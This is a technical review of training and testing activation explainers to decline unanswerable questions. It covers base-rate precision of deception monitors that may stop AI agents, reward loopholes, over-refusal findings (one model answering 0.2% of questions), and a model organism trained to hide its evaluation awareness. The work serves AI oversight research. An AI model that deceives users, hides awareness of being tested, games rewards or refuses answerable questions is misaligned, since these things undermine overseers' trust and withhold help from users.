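For an auditor who checks every answer, a wrong answer wastes only the time spent checking it. If a false lead wastes one hour and a true one is worth ten, the explainer should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 1/11, or about 9%. It should then report even weak findings, as long as it shows how weak they are. When time is limited, the auditor may not need a threshold. In the chemistry experiment, with a fixed number of laboratory tests, no filter based on uncertainty did better than testing the molecules with the best predictions.

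A monitor may act on an explainer's answer before anyone has checked it, for example by stopping an AI agent. False alarms then do more harm, but so do missed cases, so the right threshold depends on the action. A monitor could pass a conversation to a human reviewer at 10% confidence and stop the agent only at 90%. It also needs a separate way to handle "I cannot tell". If it treats that answer as an all-clear, it will miss more cases when the explainer declines more often.

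Deception is presumably rare in ordinary use, and this makes alarms much less reliable than test results suggest. Suppose a monitor asks an explainer about every conversation, "Is the model deceiving the user?" The model is deceptive in 1% of conversations. The explainer says "yes" for 80% of these and for 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 conversations, 100 are deceptive and produce 80 alarms, while the 9,900 honest ones produce 495. The share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

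$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.14$$

On a test set in which half of the conversations were deceptive, 94% of the same explainer's alarms would be right. A confidence score calibrated on that test set would therefore be 94% for alarms that are right 14% of the time in use. For 80% of its alarms to be right in use, with the same detection rate, the explainer could wrongly flag only 0.2% of honest conversations.

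Small changes in the false-alarm rate therefore have a large effect on precision. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, precision would be 45%. If a change of source raised the rate to 2.1%, as happened with the BERT email classifier, precision would fall to 28%.

Asking at more tokens raises the chance of a false alarm in each conversation. If the monitor asked about 20 positions per conversation, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of honest conversations would trigger at least one. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, so the real figure would be lower, but the threshold still has to limit false alarms per conversation rather than per question.

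Only 20 of the 9,425 "no" answers would be wrong, mostly because deception is rare in the example. A monitor that answered "no" every time would be right 99% of the time.

An alarm with 14% precision is a poor reason to stop an agent but a good way to choose what to review. The 575 flagged conversations contain 80 of the 100 deceptive ones, so a reviewer could find most of the deception by reading less than 6% of all conversations.

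### When every sample agrees on a false answer

Agreement between samples shows that an explainer tends to give one answer, but that answer may be false. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect cases in which the model is completely confident in a wrong answer. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such errors self-consistent, and counts an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer.

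Raising the agreement threshold doesn't solve this problem and can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose an oracle answers 10 to arithmetic questions 90% of the time, whatever the activation contains, and gives the right answer to some other question 80% of the time. If the auditor accepts an answer when at least eight of ten samples agree, the false answer passes in 93% of cases and the right one in 68%. If all ten must agree, the false answer still passes in 35% of cases, but the right one passes in only 11%.

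Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied why an ordinary language model's samples agree on a wrong answer. For cases where the most common answer was wrong, they estimated the model's usual preferences on the same question from its other runs, then simulated independent samples with those preferences. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models. When a fixed preference accounts for the agreement, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of that preference.

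Agreement was still informative. Its AUROC as a confidence score was between 0.61 and 0.85, and Zhang and colleagues call it "graded evidence, not certification".

Unanimous agreement can guarantee a right answer under certain conditions. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) considers a system that keeps every candidate rule consistent with its training examples and answers only when all of these rules agree. If the true rule is among them, every answer the system gives is correct. Samples from one explainer can all agree and still be wrong, because nothing ensures that any of them is right.

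Using several explainers helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Explainers that started as copies of the same target and trained on similar questions may give the same wrong answer even more often. Running the explainer on unrelated activations, or with none, tests more directly whether an agreed answer depends on the target.

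### Whether models decline when they are unsure

So far, software outside the explainer has applied the threshold to a score. Telling the explainer "Answer only if you are at least 80% confident" would be simpler, but experiments on ordinary language models suggest that such an instruction would be unreliable, even though the models seem to use an internal confidence when they decline to answer.

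*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a test of GPT-4o on 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each. The model got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When the researchers let it decline and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, it declined 56.6% of the questions, although all of them had one. Its confidence when forced to answer predicted whether it would decline far better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline, but the change was gradual, so it often answered below that level and declined above it.

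Declining so often raised accuracy on the questions it still answered only to 69.1%. GPT-4o's calibrated output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so an external threshold on them would probably have raised accuracy much more at the same coverage.

To test whether confidence causes the decision to answer or decline, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B with a vector for high or low confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions changed much less, falling from 59.2% to 53.7%. The model's confidence therefore influenced whether it declined, but was a poor guide to whether its answer was right.

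The models also followed stated thresholds only loosely. When GPT-4o's calibrated confidence was 80%, it declined half the time if told to answer only above about 46% confidence. With the same wording, Gemma declined less than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well. Someone who writes "80%" into an explainer's prompt should therefore treat it as a setting to adjust, and measure how often the explainer answers and how often it is right at each value.

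Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that make this decision. Just before a model begins its reply, it gives every possible next token a score. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer, $z_{\text{answer}}$, and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin a phrase like "I don't know":

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

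The sign of this margin matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. Across ten models and three sets of questions, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and declining about a third of the answerable ones.

The researchers found that typically about 5% of each model's components largely controlled the margin. The components that push towards answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that push towards declining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the later components reduced unsupported answers but did not eliminate them, even at 1,000 times normal strength.

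Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to read these components separately and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on the model's own margin, and it wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions instead of 32%. Moving the threshold on the margin would only have traded one kind of error for the other. The small network reduced both because the components carry information that is lost when the model adds their effects together. It also improved decisions on two question sets it had not trained on, by 6.9 points on average.

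An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B found a large gap between what can be read from a model's activations and how the model behaves. It used 2,338 answerable questions from existing collections and 1,031 with no known answer, such as predictions and matters of opinion. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each kind). Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals did not indicate that a question was unanswerable.

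This gap probably overstates how much information the model fails to use. The two kinds of question came from different sources, so the probe may have learned to tell them apart by style or subject. Some of the refusals on answerable questions may also have been sensible, since a small model can't answer every question that has an answer. A probe shows only that information is present, not that it affects whether the model declines.

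Lavi and colleagues provide better evidence on that last point. When they added their direction for unanswerable questions to a model's activations strongly enough, the model declined to answer 96% of the time. Removing the direction pushed the model to answer even when the passage did not contain the answer. Their task is also closer to an explainer's, because the model has to judge whether the material it is given answers the question.

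A similar direction may exist inside activation explainers. Researchers could look for it by recording an explainer's own activations while it responds to questions it can and cannot answer from its input. Dingeto's template stories, with their randomly chosen endings, would provide clear examples. But the same questions would have to appear in both groups, with only the input activation changed. Otherwise a probe could learn which questions are usually unanswerable instead of whether the input activation holds the answer.

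## How to train an explainer to decline

An external threshold can filter out an explainer's weak answers, but it needs a confidence score for each answer, and the best cut-off varies between data sources. Training could instead teach the explainer to reply "I cannot tell" itself. This works to some extent in ordinary question-answering models. Researchers have mostly tried other ways to reduce made-up answers in explainers, and nobody seems to have published results for an explainer trained on a large set of questions it should decline.

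### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank whenever $p > 0$. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models keep making things up partly because developers grade them in the same way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed count an answer only as right or wrong. They also asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

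Activation oracles learn from reference answers rather than exam scores, but their training still encourages guessing if "I cannot tell" is never the reference answer. Developers then favour guessing again when they compare versions of an explainer by accuracy. Suppose one explainer names the secret word for 30 targets out of 100 and declines the other 70. Another names the same 30 and guesses the rest, getting one guess in 20 right. The guesser scores 33.5% and the cautious explainer 30%, although the guesser also produces more than 66 false findings.

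Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target $t$ with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is then worth more than declining if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > t$$

A wrong answer loses 3 points at a target of 75% and 9 points at 90%. This is Chow's rule again, with the penalty chosen to produce the desired threshold. If the question states the target, one model can learn to do well at every target. An explainer trained this way could report weak leads to an auditor who asks for anything above 10%, and decline most of the time when used in an alarm set to 90%.

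### Rewarding an honest probability

Another option is to train the explainer to give an accurate probability with each answer and let the user set the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

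$$r = y - (q - y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)\,q^2$$

The expected reward's derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is below $p$ and negative when $q$ is above $p$. The expected reward is therefore highest at $q = p$, where the model reports its true chance of being right. The expected reward there is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

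For example, suppose the explainer's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.16 if it reports 40% confidence and −0.09 if it reports 90%.

The reward needs both parts. With the Brier score alone, the honest 40% answer would score −0.24 on average, while the model could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a point for a right answer removes this loophole. Damani and colleagues note that the logarithmic score, another common way to reward honest probabilities, would not remove it. If that score replaced the Brier score, the honest 40% answer would average about −0.27 even with the point for a right answer, and the deliberate mistake would still get 0.

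This reward does not teach a model to decline, because $p^2$ is never negative and even a hopeless guess is not penalized if its stated confidence is zero. A developer who wants refusals could add a fixed reward $s$ for "I cannot tell". The model should then decline when $p^2 < s$, so setting $s = 0.64$ would make it decline when $p$ is below 80%.

Damani and colleagues trained a model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, produced a model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. The new reward lowered the ECE to 0.03, and accuracy barely changed (62.1% instead of 63.0%). The model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence as a number. When the researchers left out this analysis at test time, the ECE rose to 0.09, which is still low. This matters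 for explainers because they normally reply in a sentence or two, which leaves little room for such an analysis.

The gains were smaller in other respects. On six datasets the model had not trained on, the average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 before any. The trained confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only moderately well. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, lower than the 0.72 obtained from the average probability of the answer's tokens in the ordinarily trained model. On the unfamiliar datasets, the trained confidence ranked answers better than token probability did, at 0.68 against 0.60.

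An explainer trained this way would probably stop writing "100" after every answer. It might not get much better at telling its good answers from bad ones. Forced choice already does that well when the auditor has a list of candidates.

### Labelling questions by the model's own answers

Supervised training can teach refusals directly, but someone has to decide which questions should have "I don't know" as the reference answer. The simplest method, R-Tuning, is to test the model on every question before training and replace the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model is wrong.

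These labels contain mistakes, because a model can guess correctly or fail on a question it can usually answer. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right. They applied the probe to new questions, kept the quarter with the clearest predictions, and used those predictions to decide which of these questions the model should decline. They measured success with a score out of 100 that is high only if the model both answers what it knows and declines what it does not. On trivia questions, Llama-3-8B scored 77.1, up from 74.4 with R-Tuning, and Qwen3-8B scored 77.6, up from 75.0. Qwen scored only 73.2 when trained on the quarter with the least clear predictions.

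One of their tests is closer to an explainer's task, because the model had to answer from a passage that contained the answer. The table shows the results per 100 questions. "Probe labels" refers to whichever of their two versions did better on this test. That version reads the activation at the end of the model's draft answer. The last two columns give the total value when a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as -1 or -4.

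| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Value, cost 1 | Value, cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.8 | 0 | 42.4 | −44.0 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0 | 11.8 | 27.2 | 49.2 | 13.8 |
| Probe labels | 55.8 | 9.2 | 35.0 | 46.6 | 19.0 |

Both kinds of training removed more wrong answers than right ones, but they also removed many right ones. With probe labels, the model lost about 15 right answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones. That trade-off is worthwhile for an alarm, but R-Tuning would be better for an auditor who can easily check each answer.

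Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, used repeated sampling to get cleaner labels. They counted a question as known if at least seven of the model's ten answers were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong, and dropped the rest. They then trained part of one layer, rather than training the model to write particular words. They took the difference between the model's average activations on known and unknown questions, and trained the layer to push the activations for the two kinds of question further apart along that difference.

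On questions about obscure facts, the model tried to answer 23% of the questions whose answers it did not know, down from 74%. It declined 19% of the questions whose answers it knew, compared with 18% before, but its accuracy on the known questions it answered fell from 91% to 84%. The method needed only 640 training examples to match ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800, which would help with explainers because examples with known answers are scarce. But the method would work for an explainer only if the explainer's own activations differ between questions it can and cannot answer from its input, and researchers would need to check this first.

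### Training the model or training a filter

Leaving the model unchanged and training a second component to decide which answers to show may be easier. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. They used the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, on a different scale. With a threshold $\tau$, a right answer scores $1-\tau$, a wrong one scores $-\tau$, and declining scores 0.

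One approach used reinforcement learning with this score as the reward. The other trained a copy of the model, called a selector, on 8,000 of the original model's answers. The selector reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. As an alternative that takes less compute, the researchers asked the untrained model whether its own answer was true and calibrated the result on 500 labelled questions.

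The table shows averages for thresholds of 65% and 85%. TriviaQA is the training dataset, and NQ is a different collection of factual questions. The researchers tried four versions of reinforcement learning, and the table includes the one with the highest score.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
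| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Untrained model's calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Declining every question | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning taught the model to decline, but it had no clear advantage over the low-compute filter, and its results varied between runs. The selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Its three training runs took about 2 hours of computing time, compared with 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. On NQ, however, every method did worse than declining every question. An explainer's training questions may resemble a real audit even less than TriviaQA resembles NQ.

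Terven and colleagues also identify a problem that would be severe for current oracles. For each question, the model writes several replies, and training compares each reply's reward $r_i$ with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

A positive $A_i$ makes the reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all $n$ replies are answers, each reward is $y_i - \tau$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The $\tau$ then cancels, leaving

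$$A_i = y_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_j$$

The penalty for a wrong reply no longer affects the advantage $A_i$. If all the replies are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however high the penalty. An oracle that answers nearly every question would almost never produce a refusal for training to reward, so it would first need supervised examples that make "I cannot tell" a fairly common reply.

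### Attempts to reduce invention in oracles

Bauer and colleagues changed several parts of oracle training, but none of the changes they describe made "I cannot tell" a correct answer. The most useful change was replacing the questions about system prompts with questions about what the target would go on to write in its reasoning. This change alone improved the oracle on most of their tests, made its answers more specific, and made it follow instructions better. They also took activations from text the target had written itself, because they thought these would reveal more of the target's computation than activations from web pages, but this made little difference.

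With all the changes together, vagueness fell considerably but invention only slightly. One would expect this if the new questions still require an answer even when the activation doesn't contain one.

Adding the activations at double strength reduced invention more clearly. Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models tend to give the tokens in a prompt roughly equal weight, so an oracle may rely too little on the single position that contains the activation. A stronger signal could correct this. But it amplifies uninformative activations as much as informative ones, so it adds no information about when the oracle should decline.

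They then used direct preference optimisation to try to make the finished oracle follow instructions better, invent less and be less vague. Training was unstable, and the oracle often collapsed into repeating a few kinds of output. The main difficulty was that the language model used as a judge could not reliably identify the oracle's good answers, even with a written rubric.

Reinforcement learning with a similar judge brought no significant gains either. The judge scored answers partly on whether they were specific and falsifiable and whether they added a meaningful insight. An honest "I cannot tell" would fail both criteria. A better judge applying the same rubric would probably have trained the oracle to decline even less often.

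Preference training and reinforcement learning may still suit explainers despite these failures. Bauer and colleagues remain interested in tasks where software can check the answer, but say that such tasks are hard to find. The secret-word task and Dingeto's template stories are two examples. Their right answers are known, so training would not need a judge to set the reward or choose between two answers.

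Their results on narrow tasks are another reason to consider a separate filter. When they trained an oracle on a single task, it consistently matched a linear probe but never clearly beat one. If the same is true of recognising unanswerable questions, a probe on the oracle's activations could recognise them with much less compute.

### Writing out the text before answering

AVPO, a two-stage method from Zhao and colleagues, comes closest to an explainer that declines. One model recovers text from the activation, and a second model answers questions using only that text. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an activation oracle answered 99.9% of questions. AVPO answered between 89% and 95% after preference training, depending on the model that recovered the text and the amount of training. Its best version scored 0.62 out of 1 for correct answers, compared with 0.42 for the oracle.

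The refusals were not a goal of the training. Zhao and colleagues told the answering model to always commit to its best guess and never to reply that the text lacked the answer. A refusal scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. These scores also made up 70% of the reward for the rebuilding model, which gave that model an incentive to guess.

The other 30% of the reward does favour leaving out doubtful details. It compares the set of names and numbers in the source text, $A$, with the set in the rebuilt text, $\hat{A}$:

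$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap \hat{A}|}{|A| + |\hat{A}|}$$

In the researchers' example, the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024", and the rebuilt text contains "Alice" and "London". The score is 2/(3 + 2) = 0.4. It would have been 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5 if the rebuilt text had left out "London", and 0.8 if it had correctly said "Paris". Naming a city therefore raises the expected score only if the name has more than a 25% chance of being right. The fact-checking reward for NLAs also penalises false names, but it gives no credit for covering more of the text.

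Wrong patient names were rarer before preference training than after it, so this part of the reward does not explain why the method invents so few. After preference training, about one in four of the names it gave was right, compared with about one in eleven for the best explainer trained on questions.

The answering model probably declined some questions because the rebuilt text was garbled, even though the activation may have held the answer. The rebuilt texts became more repetitive as preference training continued. With Qwen3-4B as the rebuilding model, the share of texts in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 37%, while the answer rate fell from 97% to 89%.

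The method also lost information that the oracle could read. After preference training, it got the patient's sex right only 70% of the time, the same rate as the answering model with no text.

A refusal in the second stage is only as reliable as the text from the first. One source sentence described a Mr. Smith, aged 17, with sharp chest pain. Before preference training, the rebuilt text described a 17-year-old with a sore throat, a fever and a swollen lymph node. The method answered that the patient's name was not mentioned, which looks careful, but it gave the complaint as sore throat and fever instead of chest pain. The answering model cannot distinguish between details that came from the activation and details the rebuilding model made up.

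Results from other training tasks suggest that an oracle might learn more about declining from contrasting pairs, such as "a woman of about 45, name not readable" and "Ms. Smith, 45", than from the honest answers alone. When Zhao and colleagues trained the rebuilding model only on the better text from each pair, its score for recovering the main point rose only from 0.254 to 0.257. Training it to prefer the better text over the worse one raised the score to 0.334. Macar and colleagues found a similar advantage for contrasting pairs when they trained a model to detect injected concepts.

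### Building questions that the activation cannot answer

Damani and colleagues' training set suggests how to build such examples. Answering a HotpotQA question requires two relevant paragraphs. The researchers removed neither, one or both of them, each for a third of the questions, and always supplied eight paragraphs. The model had to read the paragraphs because neither the question nor the number of paragraphs revealed whether the answer was there. An equivalent training set for an explainer would keep the question the same and change the activation. The constructions below seem to be untested as training data for explainers.

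The safest source of examples for training an explainer to decline is activations from before the answer appears in the text. In Dingeto's stories, "What does Mia go on to do?" has no answer at the fixed sentence, but it may have one a few tokens after the activity appears. Both activations come from the same story, but the explainer should decline on the first and answer on the second. The order of the details should vary, or the explainer could learn to decline whenever an activation comes from early in a text.

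Swapping activations between texts is easier and works with existing data. For the question "What is the patient's name?", a developer could supply an activation from another patient's notes in which no name appears. An activation from a football report would be too easy, because the explainer would only have to notice that the topic is wrong. Developers would also have to check each swap, because the new activation may still allow an answer. If the question is "Is this review negative?" and the new activation comes from another review, the right reply may be yes or no.

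An activation from a different layer can also lack a readable answer, as the secret-word tests on Qwen3.6-27B showed. But an answer that is harder to read may still be present. Karvonen and colleagues' prompts also include the layer number, so an oracle could learn to decline at certain layers without examining the activation. Each layer would therefore need examples the oracle should answer and examples it should decline.

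An explainer has to learn to reject false presuppositions in questions, and training it to say "I don't know" does not reliably teach this. An and colleagues' trained Qwen3-8B declined 94.5% of questions about made-up entities, compared with 78.2% for a version trained with R-Tuning. Both versions declined about 68% of questions whose premises contradict common sense. A developer could build training examples for explainers from target models that had similar fine-tuning but were given no secret, and from passages where a model does not backtrack, paired with questions that presuppose it will.

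There is some evidence that an explainer can be trained to decline. Ferrara trained a model to detect changes to its own activations, and it was almost perfect at the task, which included sham trials where the right answer was that nothing had happened. A model can therefore learn to base a negative reply on its activations, at least when the question is always the same and the alterations resemble those in training.

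For ordinary activations, nobody knows in advance which questions are answerable. A developer could use the explainer's own performance to find out, as in R-Tuning. The explainer would answer each question ten times, and if at least seven answers were wrong, the developer would make "I cannot tell" the reference answer. This method works whatever the reason for failure, and the developer only needs to know the correct answers. The developer could also split an answer into parts. If the oracle can read a patient's sex but not their name, the new reference answer could give the sex and say that the name is not readable.

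However, these labels would describe the explainer's current ability, not the contents of the activation. On the secret-word task, forced choice often found the right word after a free-text answer had failed. Labelling such cases "I cannot tell" would teach the oracle to withhold words that it can partly read. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles became worse at naming a word that was present throughout their training, which suggests that an oracle can learn to suppress information in this way. It would be safer to use the label only when forced choice or a linear probe also fails, and to drop the doubtful cases.

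### Declining too often, or for the wrong reason

Models can easily learn to decline far too often, and even a prompt can cause this. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain about factual questions. Llama-3-8B then answered only 0.2% of the questions, and GPT-5 mini answered 29%. The researchers also made GPT-5 mini guess at the questions it had declined, and found that it had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

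Zong and colleagues got better results by asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence, listing principles such as honesty, and telling it that it would score 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. It then answered 56% of the questions and withheld only 19% of its right answers. Under these scores, it should answer only when it is at least 70% likely to be right, but 64.5% of its answers were right, so it did not follow the scores closely.

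In supervised training, the share of refusals among the examples acts as a hidden threshold. Suppose an explainer cannot tell a certain group of activations apart, and a share $u$ of these examples have "I cannot tell" as the reference answer. In the rest, the most common specific answer is right with probability $p$. The ideal explainer gives "I cannot tell" a probability of $u$ and the specific answer a probability of $(1-u)p$. If it writes the more probable reply, it declines when

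$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If 20% of the examples are refusals, the threshold is 25%. At 40%, it is 67%, and at 50% or more, the explainer declines every question in the group. A developer who adds unanswerable examples until the explainer stops inventing answers may set a very strict threshold without noticing. An and colleagues saw the same trade-off in practice. They kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share with real answers. As that share rose, the numbers of right and wrong answers both increased.

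An explainer can also learn which kinds of question to decline without learning anything about activations. On the patient notes, the oracle got nearly every name wrong and nearly every sex right. If it were trained on labels based on those answers, it could easily learn to decline every question about names and answer every question about sex. Its refusals would look excellent on similar notes, but it would still decline when an activation clearly contained a name.

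The best protection is to pair each question with both kinds of activation in similar numbers. Developers can check for remaining clues by training a small classifier to predict whether the reference answer is a refusal. The classifier should see the question, the layer number and the number of activations, because the explainer sees those too, but not the activations themselves. If it does much better than chance, the explainer can use the same clues, and the examples need rebalancing.

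## How to test whether an explainer declines rightly

A good test of refusals must check whether they depend on what the activation contains, and not just on the kind of question. Nobody seems to have published such a test for activation explainers, but most of one could be built from existing benchmarks.

### Pairs that differ only in the activation

The test uses the kind of pairs suggested for training. Both examples in a pair have the same question, layer and number of activations, but only one example's activations contain the answer. An explainer that ignores the activations will treat both examples the same way, so it can't do well on both.

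The test becomes too easy if it keeps the activation and changes the question into one that has no answer, though such a test would be easier to build. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tried both approaches on 16 models that answer questions about videos, using 1,404 pairs built from simulated physical scenes. In some pairs, the unanswerable half hides the outcome behind a wall or stops before it happens. In others, the video stays the same and the question changes, for example to ask about a ball of a colour that never appears. The models typically declined the changed questions about four times as readily as the questions that the video left open.

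With secret-word models, a researcher can even keep the text the same by sending one message to two copies of the target, one with a hidden word and one with similar fine-tuning but no secret. The researcher asks the explainer for the secret word each time. The reply "there is no secret word" is correct for the second copy, so the test should accept it but record it separately from "I cannot tell".

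Denamganaï suggests getting two internal states from one text in another way, by steering the target with a persona vector and leaving the transcript unchanged. A monitor that reads only the transcript can then do no better than chance at telling the two states apart. Researchers would have to confirm that the steering worked, for instance by judging how the target continues the conversation. They would also have to check that the steered activations still resemble ordinary ones, because an explainer could otherwise identify the steered cases just from how unusual their activations are.

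The test pairs should come from a different construction than the training pairs. Otherwise an explainer can pass by recognising the construction.

### Four controls

Controls help to find out where an explainer's answers come from.

| Control | Input | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activation | The question alone | The explainer declines | It answers from the question or its own knowledge |
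| Random vector | Random numbers at the usual length | The explainer declines | It turns noise into findings |
| Another text's activation | An activation with a different answer, or none | The explainer gives the other answer, or declines | It ignores the activation |
| Text-only model | The question and the target's text | This model does worse than the explainer | The text was enough |

The highest score an explainer could get without an activation can sometimes be calculated in advance. In their calibration study, Torrielli and colleagues point out that an oracle with no activations would receive the same input for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most one time in twenty. Running the oracle without activations is still worthwhile, because this argument does not predict how often it would decline.

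Missing activations and random vectors are easy cases because they don't resemble anything a target produces. An explainer could decline on both and still make up answers when an ordinary activation doesn't contain the information asked for. Failing these controls can show that an explainer is bad, but showing that it is good requires testing it on the pairs.

Bauer and colleagues used a version of the third control, which they call the swap test, when they trained an oracle with reinforcement learning. The test checks whether the oracle's answer changes when the activations come from a meaningfully different context. On its own, it rewards an oracle that makes up a new answer for each activation and fails one that rightly declines both times. The test should therefore also check whether each new answer is right.

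The text-only control is the most demanding because the target's text usually contains a lot of information. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same task as their oracle but gave it the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this experiment only once, early in the project, and do not consider it strong evidence. They also note that an oracle that only matched such a model could still show what a particular activation contains.

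*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* illustrates how much the details of a control matter. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. The sign gives them a label for each prompt. They then asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and tried 18 ways of scoring the reply. The best had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts. The same scoring method gave 0.362 when they switched off the oracle's special training.

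That gap is large partly because the oracle had the best of 18 methods. With the same choice, the model without oracle training reached 0.580. An AUROC of 0.362 can still reflect informative scores, because reversing them would give 0.638, slightly better than the oracle. In one of the four sets, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.716 for the oracle.

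### Working out the scores

Suppose a test has 200 pairs, and the explainer responds as follows.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 90 | 30 | 80 | 200 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

It gave 170 answers, of which 90 were right. It declined 150 of the 200 unanswerable questions, and 230 questions in all:

$$\text{accuracy on answers given} = \frac{90}{120 + 50} \approx 53\%$$

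$$\text{share of unanswerable questions declined} = \frac{150}{200} = 75\%$$

$$\text{share of refusals on unanswerable questions} = \frac{150}{150 + 80} \approx 65\%$$

The second and third figures are the recall and precision of the refusals. An explainer that declined everything would have 100% recall but 50% precision, so neither figure is enough alone.

Two of the three figures also depend on the mix of questions, which the researcher chose. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, the same explainer would be right in 72% of its answers, but only 17% of its refusals would be on unanswerable questions. If nine in ten were unanswerable, those figures would be 16% and 94%. In both cases, the explainer would still decline 75% of the unanswerable questions and 40% of the answerable ones. A report should give these two rates so that an auditor can work out the rest for the mix of questions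 they expect.

The totals also don't show the results for each pair. The explainer may have answered one half correctly and declined the other in as few as 40 pairs or as many as 90. The number of such pairs is the most direct measure of whether it reads the activation.

Pramono and colleagues combine the rates into one score. They multiply the share of answerable questions that the model gets right by the difference between the two refusal rates, and count a negative difference as zero:

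$$0.45 \times (0.75 - 0.40) \approx 0.16$$

A model that always declines scores zero, and so does one that never declines. But a needless refusal lowers the score more than a wrong answer does. If the explainer had answered the 80 answerable questions that it declined, and got every one wrong, its score would have risen from 0.16 to 0.34, even though an auditor would have had 80 more false findings to deal with.

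Applying the penalties from the discussion of thresholds changes the assessment. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the explainer in the table scores 90 − 80 = 10. If a wrong one loses 4, it scores 90 − 320 = −230, and the user would be better off without it. A single score can't replace the table, because wrong answers harm some users more than others.

### Forcing an answer after each refusal

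Some of the 80 refusals on answerable questions may have been sensible. The activation contained the answer, but the explainer may not have been able to read it. The researcher can check this by making the explainer answer every question it declined.

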